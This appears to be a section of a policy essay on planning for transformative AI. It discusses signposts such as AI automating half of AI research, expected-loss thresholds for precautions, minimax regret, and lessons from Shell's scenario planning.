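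The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by whether their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some investments, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems, are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only on certain timelines, so governments should say which timeline they are assuming and when they will reconsider it.

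### Signs that should change the plan

Planners should revisit any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, one of the signs Sarma and colleagues propose. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 50% around January 2027. This is one company's own measure, and Sarma and colleagues may not have meant to include supervised work. But a government that adopted this sign would need its next plan ready almost immediately.

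Before taking expensive measures, planners should wait until AI has automated half of AI research and there is also evidence of a strong feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Such evidence could be software efficiency doubling faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Automating half the research wouldn't by itself show that the loop is strong.

For each scenario, CFG projects yearly values for the computing power of the largest training run and the AI's score on a benchmark of research tasks. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The score rises by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, so a few years of results should show which group is closer to reality. However, CFG expects the benchmark to stop being informative before scores reach about 1.7. In a fast scenario, where people would most need the benchmark,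 that would happen within four or five years.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of policies that take effect automatically when a given sign appears. They note that AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any single one causing a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. A sensible compromise is to require officials to meet and justify their plan when the sign appears, but let them decide whether to change it.

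### Vivid stories, huge losses and false alarms

A detailed scenario can mislead because it is easy to imagine and so feels probable, even though each added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario has ten details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only an 11% chance. The risk of being misled is greater with a single long narrative like *AI 2027* than with a set of contrasting ones. Planners can reduce this risk by using the story only to test plans, and by estimating the probability of something much simpler, such as ten years of progress in under two. But people may not act on a dull scenario. Wack found that most of Shell's decision centres didn't act on a warning that turned out to be right.

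The threshold formula can be abused in a different way, by assuming a very large loss. If the loss from an intelligence explosion is 20,000 instead of 20, a measure that costs 8 seems worthwhile at odds of 1 in 2,500. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe.

But the formula uses the loss that a measure averts, not the size of the catastrophe. If a measure has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a loss of 20,000, it averts an expected loss of 2, which doesn't justify a cost of 8 even if an explosion is certain. Precautions can also have disastrous results. If a power to pause research had a 2% chance of leading to abuse causing a loss of 500, its expected cost would rise from 8 to 18. If it would avert a loss of 20, the threshold would then be 90%. Acting on a small probability may still be justified, but whoever proposes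 a measure needs to explain how it would work and what could go wrong with it.

The remaining objection is that early action is wasteful if the loop never runs away. Sarma and colleagues list some of the drawbacks. Rules can favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply, hamper defensive uses of AI, and discourage research that nobody will know was lost. People tend to underestimate such losses because they are spread out and hard to see.

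Wack had a good method for this problem. His team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock came 5 or 15 years late, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Five years was the typical time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and 15 years was the typical time needed to pay it off.

Planners could do the same with the loop. Suppose a measure costs 1 a year rather than 1 in total. If no explosion comes for 5 years, it has cost 5, and the threshold for starting it is 25%. After 15 years it has cost 15, and the threshold is 75%. So a rule that costs little in its first year can be a bad investment if the explosion is late. This is a strong argument for giving such rules an expiry date. It applies less to people and skills that are useful even without an explosion. If Kwa is right that AI will automate nearly all AI research by the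 early 2030s even with a very weak loop, governments will need staff who can evaluate AI systems anyway.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

GO-Science and CFG both left probabilities out. CFG considered including them but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. GO-Science argues that more data and calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Numbers can also focus attention too narrowly. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the influenza preparations did not account for the symptomless spread of COVID-19. The national assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude an intelligence explosion under most forecasts.

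But a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities can still imply one. Under minimax regret, a common rule of this kind, planners choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. For the preparation that costs 8, the worst regret from acting is 8, if there is no explosion. The worst regret from not acting is 12, if there is one, because acting would have saved 20 at a cost of 8. Planners following the rule would therefore act. They would do so whenever the loss averted is more than twice the cost, just as if they believed the chance of an explosion was exactly 50%. Planners who used this rule to stay out of the dispute would in practice be siding with Kokotajlo.

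Even the Shell team used probabilities when it had them. Its exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region but thought success in all of them very unlikely. With three regions and independent outcomes, the chance would be under 3%. The staff's judgment helped Wack dismiss the three-miracles scenario, which otherwise looked like one possible future among several.

A plan can use probabilities without depending entirely on them. Mengesha and colleagues leave their scenarios unweighted, but a government that trusts a forecast can add weights later and see whether the ranking changes. Sarma and colleagues would rather have forecasters estimate how the outcome changes under different policies. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a particular law would lower that chance.

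Another option is to publish the threshold for each measure, meaning the probability above which it is worth taking. People can use a threshold without agreeing on a probability. Someone who won't estimate the chance of the loop may still be willing to say it is above 5%, which is enough to support standard reporting if reporting is as little of a burden as it seems. If a measure's threshold is 40%, a government that gives no estimate and does nothing is not being neutral, because it is acting as though the chance were below 40%.
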